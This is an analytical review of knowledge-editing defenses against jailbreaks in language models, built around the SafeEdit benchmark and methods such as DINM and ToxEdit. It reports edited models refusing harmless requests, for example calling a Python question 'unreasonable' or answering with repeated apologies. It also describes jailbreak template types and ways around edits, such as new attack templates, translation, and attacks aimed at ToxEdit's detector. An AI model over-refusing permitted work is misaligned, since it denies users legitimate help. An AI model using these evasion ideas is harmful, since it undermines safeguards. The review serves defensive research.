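The SafeEdit benchmark has nine categories of harmful questions: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activity, ethics, privacy, pornography and politics. GPT-4 wrote 60 questions for each. The benchmark also has 48 attack prompts, which came from websites, earlier papers and the researchers themselves. Each is a template with a slot for the question. Thirty-eight rely on pretending, for example through role play or a supposed research experiment. Five invoke a special mode in which the model's restrictions don't apply. Three disguise the request as another task, such as continuing a text or running a program, and two try to put the model in a happy or sad mood.

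A fine-tuned version of RoBERTa-large, a small language model, classifies the responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers tested it on 300 of 1,800 hand-labeled responses. On those 300, the existing judge they started from was right only 86% of the time. The classifier measures only safety, not whether a response makes sense.

For each of 1,350 test prompts, Wang and colleagues edit the original model on that prompt and check whether it now responds safely. Defense Success, the benchmark's measure of efficacy, is the share of prompts for which it does. Four generalization scores, called Defense Generalization, measure whether the same edited model responds safely when the attack is removed, the attack is changed, the question is changed, or both the attack and the question are changed. The researchers restore the original model before each new prompt, so the scores describe models with only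 one edit.

Attacks 1 to 15 belong to the training set, 16 to 30 to the validation set and 31 to 45 to the test set, and the sets share no questions. This split keeps the test attacks out of training for editors that have a training phase, such as MEND, which use them only when making the edit. DINM has no training phase and edits directly on a test prompt. Defense Success therefore measures only whether the edit worked on that prompt, and the score for new questions uses the same attack as the edit. Only the two scores with a new attack measure whether protection carries over to another jailbreak.

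The benchmark's appendix reserves attacks 46 to 48 as "out-of-domain" but doesn't state whether the new attacks in those two scores come only from this group. The unedited model's scores suggest that the new attacks come from a small or unusual set. LLaMA2-7B-Chat responded safely to 44.44% of the main test prompts, but to only 22.00% when the same questions came with other attacks. If the replacements came evenly from the same 15 templates, the two figures should be about equal. The new-attack scores may therefore rest on as few as three templates. All the templates also predate the edit, whereas a determined attacker would try new prompts until one got past the edited model.

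### How DINM chooses and edits a layer

DINM needs a harmful prompt, an unsafe response and a safe one. It runs the model on the two responses, compares the running states after each layer, and picks the layer where they are furthest apart:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell} \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2$$

The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. Wang and colleagues call the second MLP matrix of the chosen layer the toxic region. This is the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, but DINM does not compute a key or solve for an exact update. It freezes every other weight in the model and takes ten steps of gradient descent on the matrix to reduce this loss:

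$$\mathcal{L} = -0.1\,\log P_{W'}(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid [X; S]) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{W'}(\cdot \mid [q; S]) \,\big\|\, P_{W}(\cdot \mid [q; S])\big)$$

$W$ and $W'$ are the weights before and during the edit, $X$ is the harmful prompt, $Y_{\text{safe}}$ is the safe response and $q$ is a harmless question. The first term shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the safe response. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the edit has moved the model's predictions given $q$.

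$S$ is a fixed suffix that DINM appends to every query, both during and after the edit. It reads, in part, "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer." DINM therefore combines a weight edit with a small in-context edit. The suffix may help regardless of its wording, because some attacks end with the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue, and the suffix puts a new instruction between those words and the reply.

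DINM uses the unsafe response to help choose the layer, but not in the loss. This makes it more like FT-L, which also fine-tunes one layer on a desired response, than like ROME. DINM differs from FT-L mainly in how it picks the layer, in the KL term and in the suffix.

### Does a large difference show where toxicity is stored?

In Mistral, DINM picked layer 32, the last one, for all 1,350 test prompts. In LLaMA2, which also has 32 layers, it picked layer 29 for 1,147 prompts, layer 30 for 182 and layer 32 for 21. Wang and colleagues suggest that different kinds of harmful prompt trigger toxicity in the same region.

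A simpler explanation is that each layer adds to the running state, so states usually get longer with depth and the distances between them grow. For two states of equal length, the distance is the length times $\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$, where $\cos\theta$ is their cosine similarity. For example, if two states at an early layer have length 10 and a similarity of 0.9, they are about 4.5 apart. If at the last layer they have length 100 and a similarity of 0.98, they are 20 apart. DINM would then choose the last layer, even though the states point in more similar directions there. Dividing the distance by the length of the states would remove this effect.

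A large distance also doesn't show that the chosen layer produced it. The state after layer 32 includes everything the previous 31 layers added, so the difference between two responses may have arisen much earlier. In the chat models that Li and colleagues studied, harmful and harmless requests already separated in the middle layers. DINM's comparison is also less controlled than theirs, because an apology and a set of instructions differ in wording, length and tone as well as in safety. Measuring the distance between two harmless responses that differ as much in style would show how much this matters. If the distance is again largest in the last layers, the method is detecting differences in wording.

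An edit to the last layer's MLP also cannot change how the model interprets a jailbreak. Earlier layers have already processed the prompt, and the MLP's output goes almost directly into the prediction of the next token, so the edit can only change which words the model chooses. That may be enough if the state computed by the earlier layers already separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues also report that edits generalize between categories, which they attribute to a shared toxic region. Among prompts that had succeeded against the unedited model, an edit on one category protected against more than 70% of those in each other category in LLaMA2 and more than 95% in Mistral. But SafeEdit's safe responses all follow the same pattern, and a model that had only learned to begin with an apology would produce the same result.

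### Results against other editors

Wang and colleagues compared DINM with FT-L, MEND and Ext-Sub. Ext-Sub, which Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, does not try to locate a toxic region.

Ext-Sub uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small matrix to add to them. Hu and colleagues trained an "expert" module on ordinary instructions and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. Earlier work had subtracted the anti-expert from the expert. Hu and colleagues argued that this also removes useful skills, because even toxic text requires grammar and coherence, so Ext-Sub subtracts only what the anti-expert does not share with the expert.

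The calculation runs row by row. Let $v^+$ be a row of the expert's matrix and $v^-$ the same row of the anti-expert's. Scaling both to length 1 and adding them gives a direction halfway between, which represents their common skills. The projection of $v^-$ onto this direction is the shared part, and the remainder $r$ is what Ext-Sub treats as toxic. The new row is

$$v' = v^+ - \lambda r$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. For example, take $v^+ = (1, 0)$ and $v^- = (0, 1)$. The common direction is $(1, 1)$, the shared part of $v^-$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and $r$ is $(-0.5, 0.5)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the new row is $(1.5, -0.5)$, whereas plain subtraction gives $(1, -1)$. Ext-Sub thus pushes less hard against the anti-expert and also strengthens the expert.

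Hu and colleagues tested Ext-Sub on offensive language, not jailbreaks. They gave 200 instructions, half of them toxic, to LLaMA-7B and counted the responses that Detoxify scored above 0.8. Such responses made up 12.5% of the total with an expert trained on the Alpaca-GPT4 instructions. Plain subtraction reduced the share to 10.0%, and Ext-Sub, at its best setting, reduced it to 6.0%.

The table gives the percentage of safe responses on SafeEdit, for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and then Mistral-7B-v0.1. Ext-Sub has no score for the edited prompt because it learns from the whole training set.

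| | Edited prompt | Question alone | New attack | New question | Both new | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 44.44 / 41.33 | 84.30 / 50.00 | 22.00 / 47.22 | 46.59 / 43.26 | 21.15 / 48.70 | 43.51 / 47.30 |
| FT-L | 97.70 / 69.85 | 89.67 / 54.44 | 47.48 / 50.93 | 96.53 / 59.89 | 38.81 / 51.81 | 68.12 / 54.27 |
| MEND | 92.88 / 88.74 | 87.05 / 70.66 | 42.92 / 56.41 | 88.99 / 80.96 | 30.93 / 56.44 | 62.47 / 66.12 |
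| Ext-Sub | – | 85.70 / 54.22 | 43.96 / 42.11 | 59.22 / 74.33 | 46.81 / 41.81 | 58.92 / 53.12 |
| DINM | 96.02 / 95.41 | 95.58 / 99.19 | 77.28 / 95.00 | 96.55 / 99.56 | 77.54 / 93.59 | 86.74 / 96.84 |

The averages for FT-L differ from the published ones, 74.04 and 57.38, which mistakenly include Defense Success.

In LLaMA2, DINM's advantage over FT-L comes almost entirely from new attacks. When only the question changes, FT-L scores 96.53%, about the same as DINM. When the attack changes too, FT-L drops to 38.81%, apparently because it teaches the model to apologize whenever a prompt uses one particular template. DINM scores 77.54% on these prompts, so more than a fifth of the jailbreaks still work.

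Mistral's higher scores are less relevant to jailbreaks because Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model, without the safety training that LLaMA2-7B-Chat has had. The unedited model responds safely to about half of the prompts whether or not they contain an attack, so the attacks have little refusal behavior to bypass. DINM teaches this model to refuse, which is useful but probably easier than getting a model that already refuses to keep refusing under attack.

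### How much does the suffix contribute?

Wang and colleagues tested DINM with its parts removed. On the hardest inputs, new questions with new attacks, they obtained these percentages of safe responses:

| | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.15 | 48.70 |
| Suffix alone | 55.33 | 74.81 |
| Edit alone | 52.17 | 60.60 |
| Edit and suffix | 77.54 | 93.59 |

In LLaMA2 the suffix alone adds 34 points and the edit alone adds 31. In Mistral the suffix adds 26 and the edit 12. Adding a sentence or two to the prompt therefore does at least as much against new jailbreaks as editing the toxic layer. In both models the suffix alone also beats FT-L, MEND and Ext-Sub on these inputs. The paper doesn't describe giving those editors the suffix, so the previous table partly compares a method that has a safety prompt with methods that don't.

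The edit still raises the score over the suffix alone, by 22 points in LLaMA2 and 19 in Mistral. It mostly blocks the attack template it was trained on, while the suffix gives broader but weaker protection. On new questions using that template, the edit alone reached 98.91% in LLaMA2 and 95.40% in Mistral, compared with 63.41% and 62.22% for the suffix alone.

The wording of the suffix also matters. Wang and colleagues tried a more explicit version that tells the model to refuse unsafe requests directly. With it, LLaMA2's score for the same question with a new attack rose from 77.28% to 90.89%, but they noted that it caused more side effects on other tasks. Even with the usual suffix, models edited with DINM decline some harmless questions, which Lu and colleagues later measured separately.

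By contrast, removing the KL term made almost no difference. The average of the five safety scores rose slightly, from 88.59% to 89.96% in LLaMA2 and from 96.55% to 97.40% in Mistral. Trivia accuracy rose by 1.4 points in LLaMA2 and fell by 1.5 in Mistral. This is not surprising, since the term compares predictions on only one harmless question per edit.

Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the suffix, whereas a weight edit stays in the model wherever it is run. The weight edit loses this advantage when a company serves the model through its own interface, because users can't leave the suffix out.

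### Does the choice of layer matter?

When Wang and colleagues edited a random layer and kept the suffix, the average of the five scores fell from 88.59% to 80.26% in LLaMA2 and from 96.55% to 67.88% in Mistral. They concluded that locating the toxic region is very important. The appendix's scores for individual layers in Mistral show that the "random" layer in the main comparison was layer 1.

| Layer edited in Mistral | Edited prompt | Both new | Average of five scores |
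|---|---|---|---|
| None (suffix alone) | 60.88 | 74.81 | 71.64 |
| 1 | 70.57 | 62.07 | 67.88 |
| 15 | 80.75 | 68.72 | 76.73 |
| 31 | 75.59 | 77.89 | 77.57 |
| 32 (DINM's choice) | 95.41 | 93.59 | 96.55 |

Layer 1 is a poor control because editing it was worse on average than not editing at all. Comparing layer 32 with layer 1 therefore shows a larger gap than comparing it with layer 15 or 31. Moving the edit from layer 15 to layer 31 improves the average by less than one point, while moving it from 31 to 32 improves it by 19. This pattern gives little support to Wang and colleagues' reading of the table, which is that edits work better the closer they are to the toxic layer. If toxicity were concentrated near the end of the network, layer 31 should do much better than layer 15.

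The first column shows that edits at the other layers often failed even on the prompt they were trained on, which may be another reason for the jump. Wang and colleagues list one learning rate for Mistral, $10^{-5}$, alongside layer 32, and don't report adjusting it for the other layers. Ten small steps may be enough at the last layer, where a change acts directly on word choice, but not elsewhere. In that case, the table compares a finished edit with three unfinished ones. A fair comparison would train each layer until the edit works on its own prompt, then test how well it generalizes.

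The LLaMA2 result comes closer to this. The learning rate was 50 times higher, and the random-layer edit succeeded on its own prompt 96.88% of the time, slightly more often than DINM. On new questions with new attacks, it scored 60.07%, only 5 points above the suffix alone, while DINM scored 77.54%. So the choice of layer seems to affect how well a successful edit generalizes. This is the paper's best evidence for choosing the layer carefully, although comparing against one random layer isn't enough to establish how unusual layers 29 and 30 are.

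The evidence for DINM's method of choosing a layer is weaker. As in Hase and colleagues' experiments on facts, the layer may matter while the method of choosing it for each example adds little. DINM picks the same layer for every prompt in Mistral and one of two neighboring layers for nearly every prompt in LLaMA2. A developer could probably get the same results by trying each layer on the validation set and always using the best one, without a theory of where toxicity is stored.

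### Is one edit better than fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains all of a model's weights on safe responses, and DPO here starts from the resulting model. Both use 4,050 training examples, so Wang and colleagues built a second test set that shares no text with these or with the examples used for DINM. For DINM, they averaged the results of three models, each edited with a different example. They also tested Self-Reminder, which changes no weights and surrounds the query with reminders to respond safely. Each cell gives two percentages of safe responses, the first for questions alone and the second for new questions with new attacks.

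| | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.44 / 47.41 | 50.37 / 45.55 |
| Self-Reminder | 91.48 / 64.32 | 44.44 / 60.49 |
| SFT | 91.85 / 70.74 | 92.59 / 82.47 |
| DPO | 91.11 / 77.28 | 95.55 / 91.85 |
| DINM | 97.04 / 87.37 | 99.75 / 94.48 |

This is an impressive result for a method that needs one example and ten steps. However, the size of DINM's lead over DPO in LLaMA2 is uncertain because the published figures disagree. In the table, DINM averages 92.20% over the two scores, against 84.20% for DPO. The three individual edits listed in the paper's appendix average 88.23%. *NLPCC2024 RegulatingLLM*, the web page for a competition that uses the same test set, gives two scores for DINM that average 89.69%. According to the page, its content takes precedence where it differs from the paper. Its scores for the unedited model, SFT and DPO match the table above. DINM's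 lead is therefore between 4 and 8 points.

The choice of example also matters. The three edits in the appendix averaged 84.32%, 87.53% and 92.84%, so the weakest matched DPO. A developer using DINM would have to try several examples and keep the best, which requires a validation set and reduces the method's data advantage.

The suffix complicates this comparison too. Wang and colleagues report no scores for SFT or DPO with DINM's suffix, or for the suffix alone on this test set. In the main test, the suffix raised an unedited LLaMA2's score by 34 points, and even a fraction of that gain would put DPO ahead here. The DPO and SFT models of Mistral also appear to have been trained far too much, since their trivia accuracy fell from 51.24% to 6.12% and 10.25%. Models trained less heavily might have refused fewer jailbreaks, but they would have been a more realistic alternative.

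### Safe responses that consist of repetition

Jailbreaking a model is hard once it has stopped producing sensible text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models edited with DINM tend to repeat sentences. In one of their examples, the edited Mistral responds to a jailbreak about selling stolen art by repeating a warning about the law over and over, which counts as a successful defense on the benchmark. Hu and colleagues had avoided this problem by excluding models with highly repetitive output from their reported toxicity scores.

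*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* measured how often this happens. The researchers applied DINM to six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested each on 50 SafeEdit prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the responses were safe, and a separate program flagged extreme repetition. With ten steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, DINM nearly eliminated unsafe responses, but the output of Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B consisted almost entirely of repetition, a failure the researchers call pseudo-detoxification. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe responses without noticeable repetition.

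Wang and colleagues used that learning rate for LLaMA2 but a fiftieth of it for Mistral, so this first result is somewhat unfair to DINM on Mistral. But the researchers also tried five learning rates, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$, with 1 to 15 steps. For Mistral, larger edits gave fewer unsafe responses and more repetition. At small learning rates, unsafe responses declined with each step but leveled off well above zero, and repetition still rose. This is hard to reconcile with the 95.41% success that Wang and colleagues reported for Mistral at $10^{-5}$. The two papers used different judges, and the later one used far fewer prompts. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

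Success on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that edits can accumulate. A developer using DINM would probably edit the model again whenever a new jailbreak appeared, whereas SafeEdit resets the model each time. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* tests ten edits in a row, checking all ten prompts after each edit and counting both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures. Failures fell steadily only in Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became increasingly repetitive. In Ministral-8B the edits interfered with each other and unsafe responses increased, and even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. The test used a single sample of ten prompts in one order, so the exact numbers mean little, but five of the six models failed it.

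Translation is another simple way around an edit. The same researchers edited models on English prompts and tested them in eight other languages. In most models the protection largely failed to carry over, with Qwen2-7B again the main exception. Attackers already translate harmful requests into languages with less training data to get past a model's safety training.

### Does DINM erase toxicity?

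Wang and colleagues argue that SFT and DPO leave the toxic region in place and bypass it, whereas DINM reduces the toxicity of the region itself. Their evidence comes from Mistral and follows the method of Lee and colleagues. They trained a probe on comments labeled for toxicity, then measured the average cosine similarity between the probe direction and the value vectors in the edited matrix. This average fell by 2.72% after DINM but hardly changed after SFT and DPO. On 1,350 harmful prompts, the activations that feed into the matrix shifted considerably after SFT and DPO but not at all after DINM.

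The shift is zero because DINM freezes every weight except the matrix. The activations that feed into the matrix depend only on the prompt and on earlier weights, so the edit cannot change them on the same prompt. Even an edit that made the model more toxic would have produced zero shift. The comparison does confirm that SFT and DPO act at least partly by changing what reaches the layer, as expected of methods that change weights throughout the model.

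The fall of 2.72% is more informative, but it is far too small to explain why the rate of safe responses to related prompts doubled. The probe was also trained on offensive comments, while most of SafeEdit's questions concern other kinds of harm, so the probe direction may have little to do with whether a model explains how to commit fraud. The average also mixes vectors that point toward the probe direction with vectors that point away from it, and Yang and colleagues found many of both in their four models. If the two kinds nearly cancel out here, the average is close to zero, and 2.72% of it is a very small change. The paper doesn't report the same measure for an edit to a random layer, or for a random direction in place of the probe, either of which would show how large a change to expect by chance.

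A more likely explanation is that DINM adds a push toward refusal without removing what the matrix already contained. Its loss trains the model to produce an apology, and ten gradient steps can achieve that by adding new content that would usually outweigh the old. According to the bypass account, DPO does something similar, but DINM changes only a single matrix.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the stronger claim, saying that DINM makes "permanent parameter adjustments" while SFT and DPO may only suppress toxic parameters. It cites Wang and colleagues for this and adds no independent evidence. Permanence also doesn't distinguish the methods, because SFT and DPO change the weights permanently too. Wang and colleagues were more careful, and described their account of the mechanism as hypothetical.

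One could test the claim by trying to restore the unsafe behavior, as Lee and colleagues did for DPO. A researcher could briefly fine-tune the DINM-edited model on unrelated data, or on a few unsafe responses, and count how many examples it takes before the model complies with harmful requests again. If DINM had erased the capability, the edited model should need many more examples than one trained with DPO. Wang and colleagues report no such test.

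## Why do detoxified models refuse harmless requests?

SafeEdit's Defense Success score and its four generalization scores use only harmful prompts, so a model that refused every prompt would score 100% on all five. SafeEdit relies on trivia questions and news summaries to catch such a model, which would fail both. But Lu and colleagues found that an edited model can refuse or garble nearly every ordinary instruction and still answer trivia about as well as before. After an edit with DINM, which fine-tunes one matrix toward a refusal, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct responded safely to 99.40% of related harmful prompts, and its trivia accuracy fell only from 64.83% to 62.98%. When they asked it what to eat when sick, it generated one apology after another.

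### Measuring the damage to ordinary requests

Ordinary instructions, such as a request for an apology email, resemble harmful requests more closely than trivia questions do. Lu and colleagues' measure for them is called Defense Locality:

$$\mathrm{DL} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_{W'}([S; q]),\; f_{W}([S; q])\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a harmless instruction, $S$ is a safety instruction that accompanies it, and $f_W$ and $f_{W'}$ are the model before and after the edit. $\mathrm{sim}$ uses a small language model to score how similar two responses are in meaning. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the harmless instructions, and the published scores are this average multiplied by 100.

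Defense Locality is only informative alongside the generalization scores, because an edit that changes nothing scores 100. It also doesn't distinguish refusals from gibberish, since both differ from the original answer. Both models receive the safety instruction $S$, so refusals of harmless requests caused by $S$ itself don't count against the edit.

Lu and colleagues also measured the fluency of responses to harmless requests as the entropy of their phrases, which is low when a few phrases make up most of the text. The unedited LLaMA3 scored 7.89 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common phrases. After DINM it scored 1.20 bits, equivalent to about two.

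### What the re-evaluation found

Lu and colleagues compared DINM with FT-L, WISE, and their own method, ToxEdit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) designed WISE for long series of factual edits. It copies the second MLP matrix $W$ of one layer and edits only the copy, $W'$. For each query, it chooses between the two matrices based on how much their outputs would differ, $\lVert (W' - W)a \rVert_2$, where $a$ holds the layer's neuron activations. Training makes this difference large for edited queries and small for unrelated ones, and WISE uses the copy when the difference exceeds the smallest value recorded for any edited query.

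Each cell below gives three numbers: the average of the four generalization scores, Defense Locality, and trivia accuracy. Three of the averages (FT-L and ToxEdit on LLaMA2, and ToxEdit on Mistral) differ slightly from the published averages, which don't match the scores they summarize.

| | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 32.97 / – / 64.83 | 43.51 / – / 55.15 | 20.63 / – / 59.18 |
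| FT-L | 90.57 / 64.65 / 63.03 | 68.12 / 76.01 / 55.43 | 19.75 / 95.40 / 59.57 |
| WISE | 78.10 / 61.41 / 62.99 | 57.81 / 75.01 / 55.11 | 25.10 / 82.89 / 59.57 |
| DINM | 99.40 / 3.92 / 62.98 | 86.74 / 13.55 / 53.37 | 73.95 / 66.16 / 59.57 |
| ToxEdit | 98.55 / 95.36 / 62.69 | 98.46 / 98.02 / 53.73 | 97.76 / 94.62 / 59.35 |

After DINM edited LLaMA3, the model's answers to harmless instructions had almost nothing in common with the original model's (a locality of 3.92). Locality on LLaMA2 was 13.55. One edited model refused to compare Python with JavaScript and called the question "unreasonable". That word may come from DINM's suffix, which tells the model to answer reasonable requests. Mistral kept more of its normal behavior, with a locality of 66.16, but the edit protected it less well.

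The trivia scores show almost none of this. Mistral scored exactly 59.57% after editing with FT-L, WISE or DINM, slightly above the unedited model, even though locality ranged from 66 to 95 across the three methods. Three different edits are unlikely to produce identical accuracy by chance, so the trivia test may not have detected the edits at all.

FT-L's edit to Mistral barely worked beyond its own prompt, so its locality score of 95.40 is not a sign of success. After the edit, Mistral responded safely to only 12.20% of harmful questions asked without an attack, down from 38.89%. WISE also made LLaMA2 less safe on such questions, reducing its safe responses from 84.30% to 64.63%.

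WISE did much better when editing facts. On zsRE questions with LLaMA-2-7B, it kept a perfect locality score of 1.00 after 1,000 edits, when ROME's had fallen to 0.00. But those locality questions had little to do with the edits. Harmless instructions are harder to separate from harmful ones, and WISE's locality on the harmless instructions was between 61 and 83.

DINM's figures call for caution for two reasons. On LLaMA2, the safety scores for DINM, FT-L and the unedited model match those in the original DINM paper to the second decimal, so Lu and colleagues probably copied them instead of measuring them again. The original paper also did not test LLaMA3, so it offered no settings for that model. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* later tuned DINM for each model, counting repetitive output as failure, and chose a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for its 8-billion-parameter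 Llama model, a tenth of the rate that the DINM paper used for LLaMA2. A gentler edit might have damaged LLaMA3 less than the one in the table, though it would probably have improved safety less too.

### Why the edit spreads

As with ROME, how far a DINM edit spreads to other prompts depends on how much their activations overlap with those of the edited prompt. DINM uses gradient descent instead of ROME's formula, but each gradient step on a single matrix changes it in a similar way, by adding columns of corrections multiplied by rows of activations.

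The model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests are likely to overlap heavily at the point where a refusal begins. Chat models put the same formatting tokens between every request and its reply, and the model chooses the first word of the reply from its state at the last of these tokens. Ten training steps that make "I am sorry" more likely at that position can therefore affect many other requests. DINM's KL term is a weak safeguard against this because it uses only one harmless question per edit.

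Suppose another jailbreak overlaps the edited prompt by 0.6 and a harmless request overlaps it by 0.5. An edit strong enough to make the model refuse that jailbreak also pushes the harmless request toward refusal, five-sixths as hard. Weakening the edit until the model answers the harmless request would probably let the jailbreak succeed again. A classifier with a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 could instead apply the full push to the jailbreak and none to the harmless request.

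### How ToxEdit decides when to refuse

ToxEdit puts such a threshold inside the model. Lu and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. They collect 4,000 harmful prompts, some with jailbreaks and some without, and 2,000 harmless ones from SafeEdit's training set. They add a safety instruction to each, run the model on it, and record the state at the last token after every layer.
2. For each layer, they train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. They keep the layer whose SVM does best on validation data. In all three models, layers 10 to 15 worked best, with nearly perfect scores.
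3. They copy the second MLP matrix at that layer and train only the copy, for ten steps, to produce a safe response to a harmful prompt. They leave out DINM's term for harmless questions, because such questions aren't supposed to reach the copy.
4. When the model runs, the SVM labels the prompt harmful or harmless. Harmful prompts pass through the edited copy and harmless ones through the original matrix.

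The results look excellent. Average generalization was about 98% in all three models, and locality was between 94.62 and 98.02. Performance on the older tests fell only slightly, and the largest drop in trivia accuracy was just over two points.

Lu and colleagues then removed parts of the method on LLaMA3:

| | Edited prompt | New attack | Average of four generalization scores | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
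| Full ToxEdit | 97.78 | 98.96 | 98.55 | 95.36 |
| No detector (every prompt uses the edited copy) | 98.13 | 99.06 | 99.29 | 6.71 |
| No safety instruction | 81.31 | 89.98 | 88.39 | 74.79 |
| No jailbreaks in the detector's training data | 95.55 | 75.88 | 84.93 | 78.79 |

Without the detector, locality fell to 6.71, nearly as low as DINM's. The edited copy therefore behaves much like the model that refuses everything, and almost all of ToxEdit's ability to distinguish between requests comes from the SVM. ToxEdit's protection against new attacks also depends on the detector. When Lu and colleagues trained the SVM without jailbreak examples, the share of safe responses to the same questions under other attacks fell from 98.96% to 75.88%.

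A locality of 95.36 implies that the detector wrongly flags roughly 5% of harmless instructions. This estimate rests on the assumption that harmless prompts get their original answer, with a similarity of 100, when the detector passes them, and an average similarity of 6.71 when it flags them.

The detector's training and test instructions both come from SafeEdit, which makes classification easier. Lu and colleagues also trained a detector on 500 harmful prompts from other benchmarks and 500 harmless ones written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. With this detector, ToxEdit still blocked nearly all the harmful prompts in SafeEdit, but its locality fell to about 65. By the same estimate, the detector flags almost 40% of harmless instructions. Lu and colleagues describe the locality score as better than previous methods, but FT-L had already reached 64.65 on the same model. They conclude that ToxEdit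 does not depend strongly on its training data, which seems true of how well it blocks harmful prompts but not of how often it flags harmless ones.

### Is ToxEdit an edit or a classifier with a switch?

ToxEdit fits the usual definition of knowledge editing, since it changes some responses and leaves most others alone. Researchers already count SERAC as an editor, and it also relies on a classifier. ToxEdit's detector also depends on what the model has learned, because a flat boundary can separate the two kinds of request only if the model's internal state already differs between them. Lu and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy with much smaller training sets, which suggests that the SVM uses an existing distinction instead of learning a complicated new one.

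The mathematics is also closer to an ordinary edit than it may seem. ToxEdit's output at the edited layer is

$$Wa + g(h)\,(W^* - W)\,a$$

where $a$ holds the neuron activations, $W^*$ is the edited copy, and $g(h)$ is 1 if the SVM flags the state $h$ and 0 otherwise. In ROME's formula, the overlap with the edited key plays a similar role to $g$. ROME's overlap varies smoothly and comes from one subject, whereas ToxEdit's $g$ is all or nothing and comes from thousands of labeled prompts.

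The argument for calling ToxEdit a switch starts from the ablation. If the edited copy refuses nearly everything it receives, a fixed apology would probably get similar safety and locality scores. Lu and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would show whether editing the matrix adds anything to the detector. The original matrix also stays in the model unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can remove the detector and restore the old behavior without further training. Nothing in the experiment suggests that ToxEdit has found or removed a store of unsafe behavior.

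Overall, the switch is the better description of how ToxEdit works. This matters less to a company that serves a model through its own interface and wants it to refuse the right requests. But it weakens one attraction of editing, that a single example might be enough. It also gives attackers a clear target, because a jailbreak that keeps the model's state on the harmless side of one flat boundary never reaches the edited copy. Lu and colleagues tested existing jailbreak templates, but not attacks written to fool the detector.

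### Can a weight edit be selective without a switch?

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) edits weights without a detector. It first finds a refusal direction for each layer by subtracting a component's average output in responses that comply from its average output in responses that refuse. It then makes small rank-one changes to selected attention heads and MLP neurons across the network. Each change adds output along the refusal direction, in proportion to how strongly the component already responds to the input along that direction. If the component usually works against refusal, the change subtracts that output instead.

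They tested LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on about 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe questions that cautious models often refuse. This is a harder test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) than SafeEdit's apology emails. The edit raised the refusal rate on two kinds of jailbreak from 49.9% to 88.2%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 60.1% to about 66%. With activation steering, which adds a refusal direction while the model runs, the model refused only 60.5% of the jailbreaks at about the same level of over-refusal.

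The increase of six points is modest partly because the original model already refused most of these prompts. It answered only about 40% of them, and after the edit it stopped answering roughly one in seven of those. So the edit was far more selective than a general shift toward refusal, but it also substantially lowered the model's average accuracy on math, programming and common-sense questions, from 35.5% to 28.0%.

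Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit, a factual editor that restricts each weight change to directions that protected inputs don't use. They protected harmless instructions and edited one MLP layer about a third of the way through the network. The refusal rate on jailbreaks rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%, which they attribute to both the restriction and editing a single layer. Lu and colleagues' results make the single layer a less likely cause, because ToxEdit's copy also edits one middle layer and produces refusals in the same LLaMA2 model. The restriction is a more likely cause. In the earlier example, the harmless request has an overlap of 0.5 with the edited prompt, so AlphaEdit would rule out the harmless request's direction altogether, even though a threshold could still separate the two kinds of request.

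A very different edit also produced refusals with little apparent over-refusal. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared matched harmful and harmless prompts to select rows of weight matrices in four instruction-tuned models, then set those rows to zero. They report that the edited models refused requests involving hate and crime but rarely refused harmless ones. Zeroing random rows in the same layers did not have this effect. However, two ways of scoring the rows selected largely different sets, and zeroing either set installed refusal, so a selective edit can succeed without identifying a unique place where refusal is stored.

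### Testing with requests that only sound harmful

A defense can refuse few harmless prompts from one set and many more from another, even if it doesn't edit weights. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defenses for diffusion language models, which don't write text strictly from left to right. Self-Reminder, the prompt-based defense that DINM's developers also tested, and another defense, RPO, refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, math and programming questions. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts worded to resemble unsafe ones, the undefended model refused 12.22%. Self-Reminder raised this by 8.34 points and RPO by 16.11.

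DINM and ToxEdit both add safety instructions of their own, which may have a similar effect. Defense Locality can't detect this effect because the unedited model receives the same instruction. Testing the edited model on XSTest against the original model without any safety instruction would show how much the edit and the instruction together increase refusals of harmless requests. Lu and colleagues did not run this test, so ToxEdit's locality of 95 is little evidence of how it would handle a question such as how to kill a computer process.

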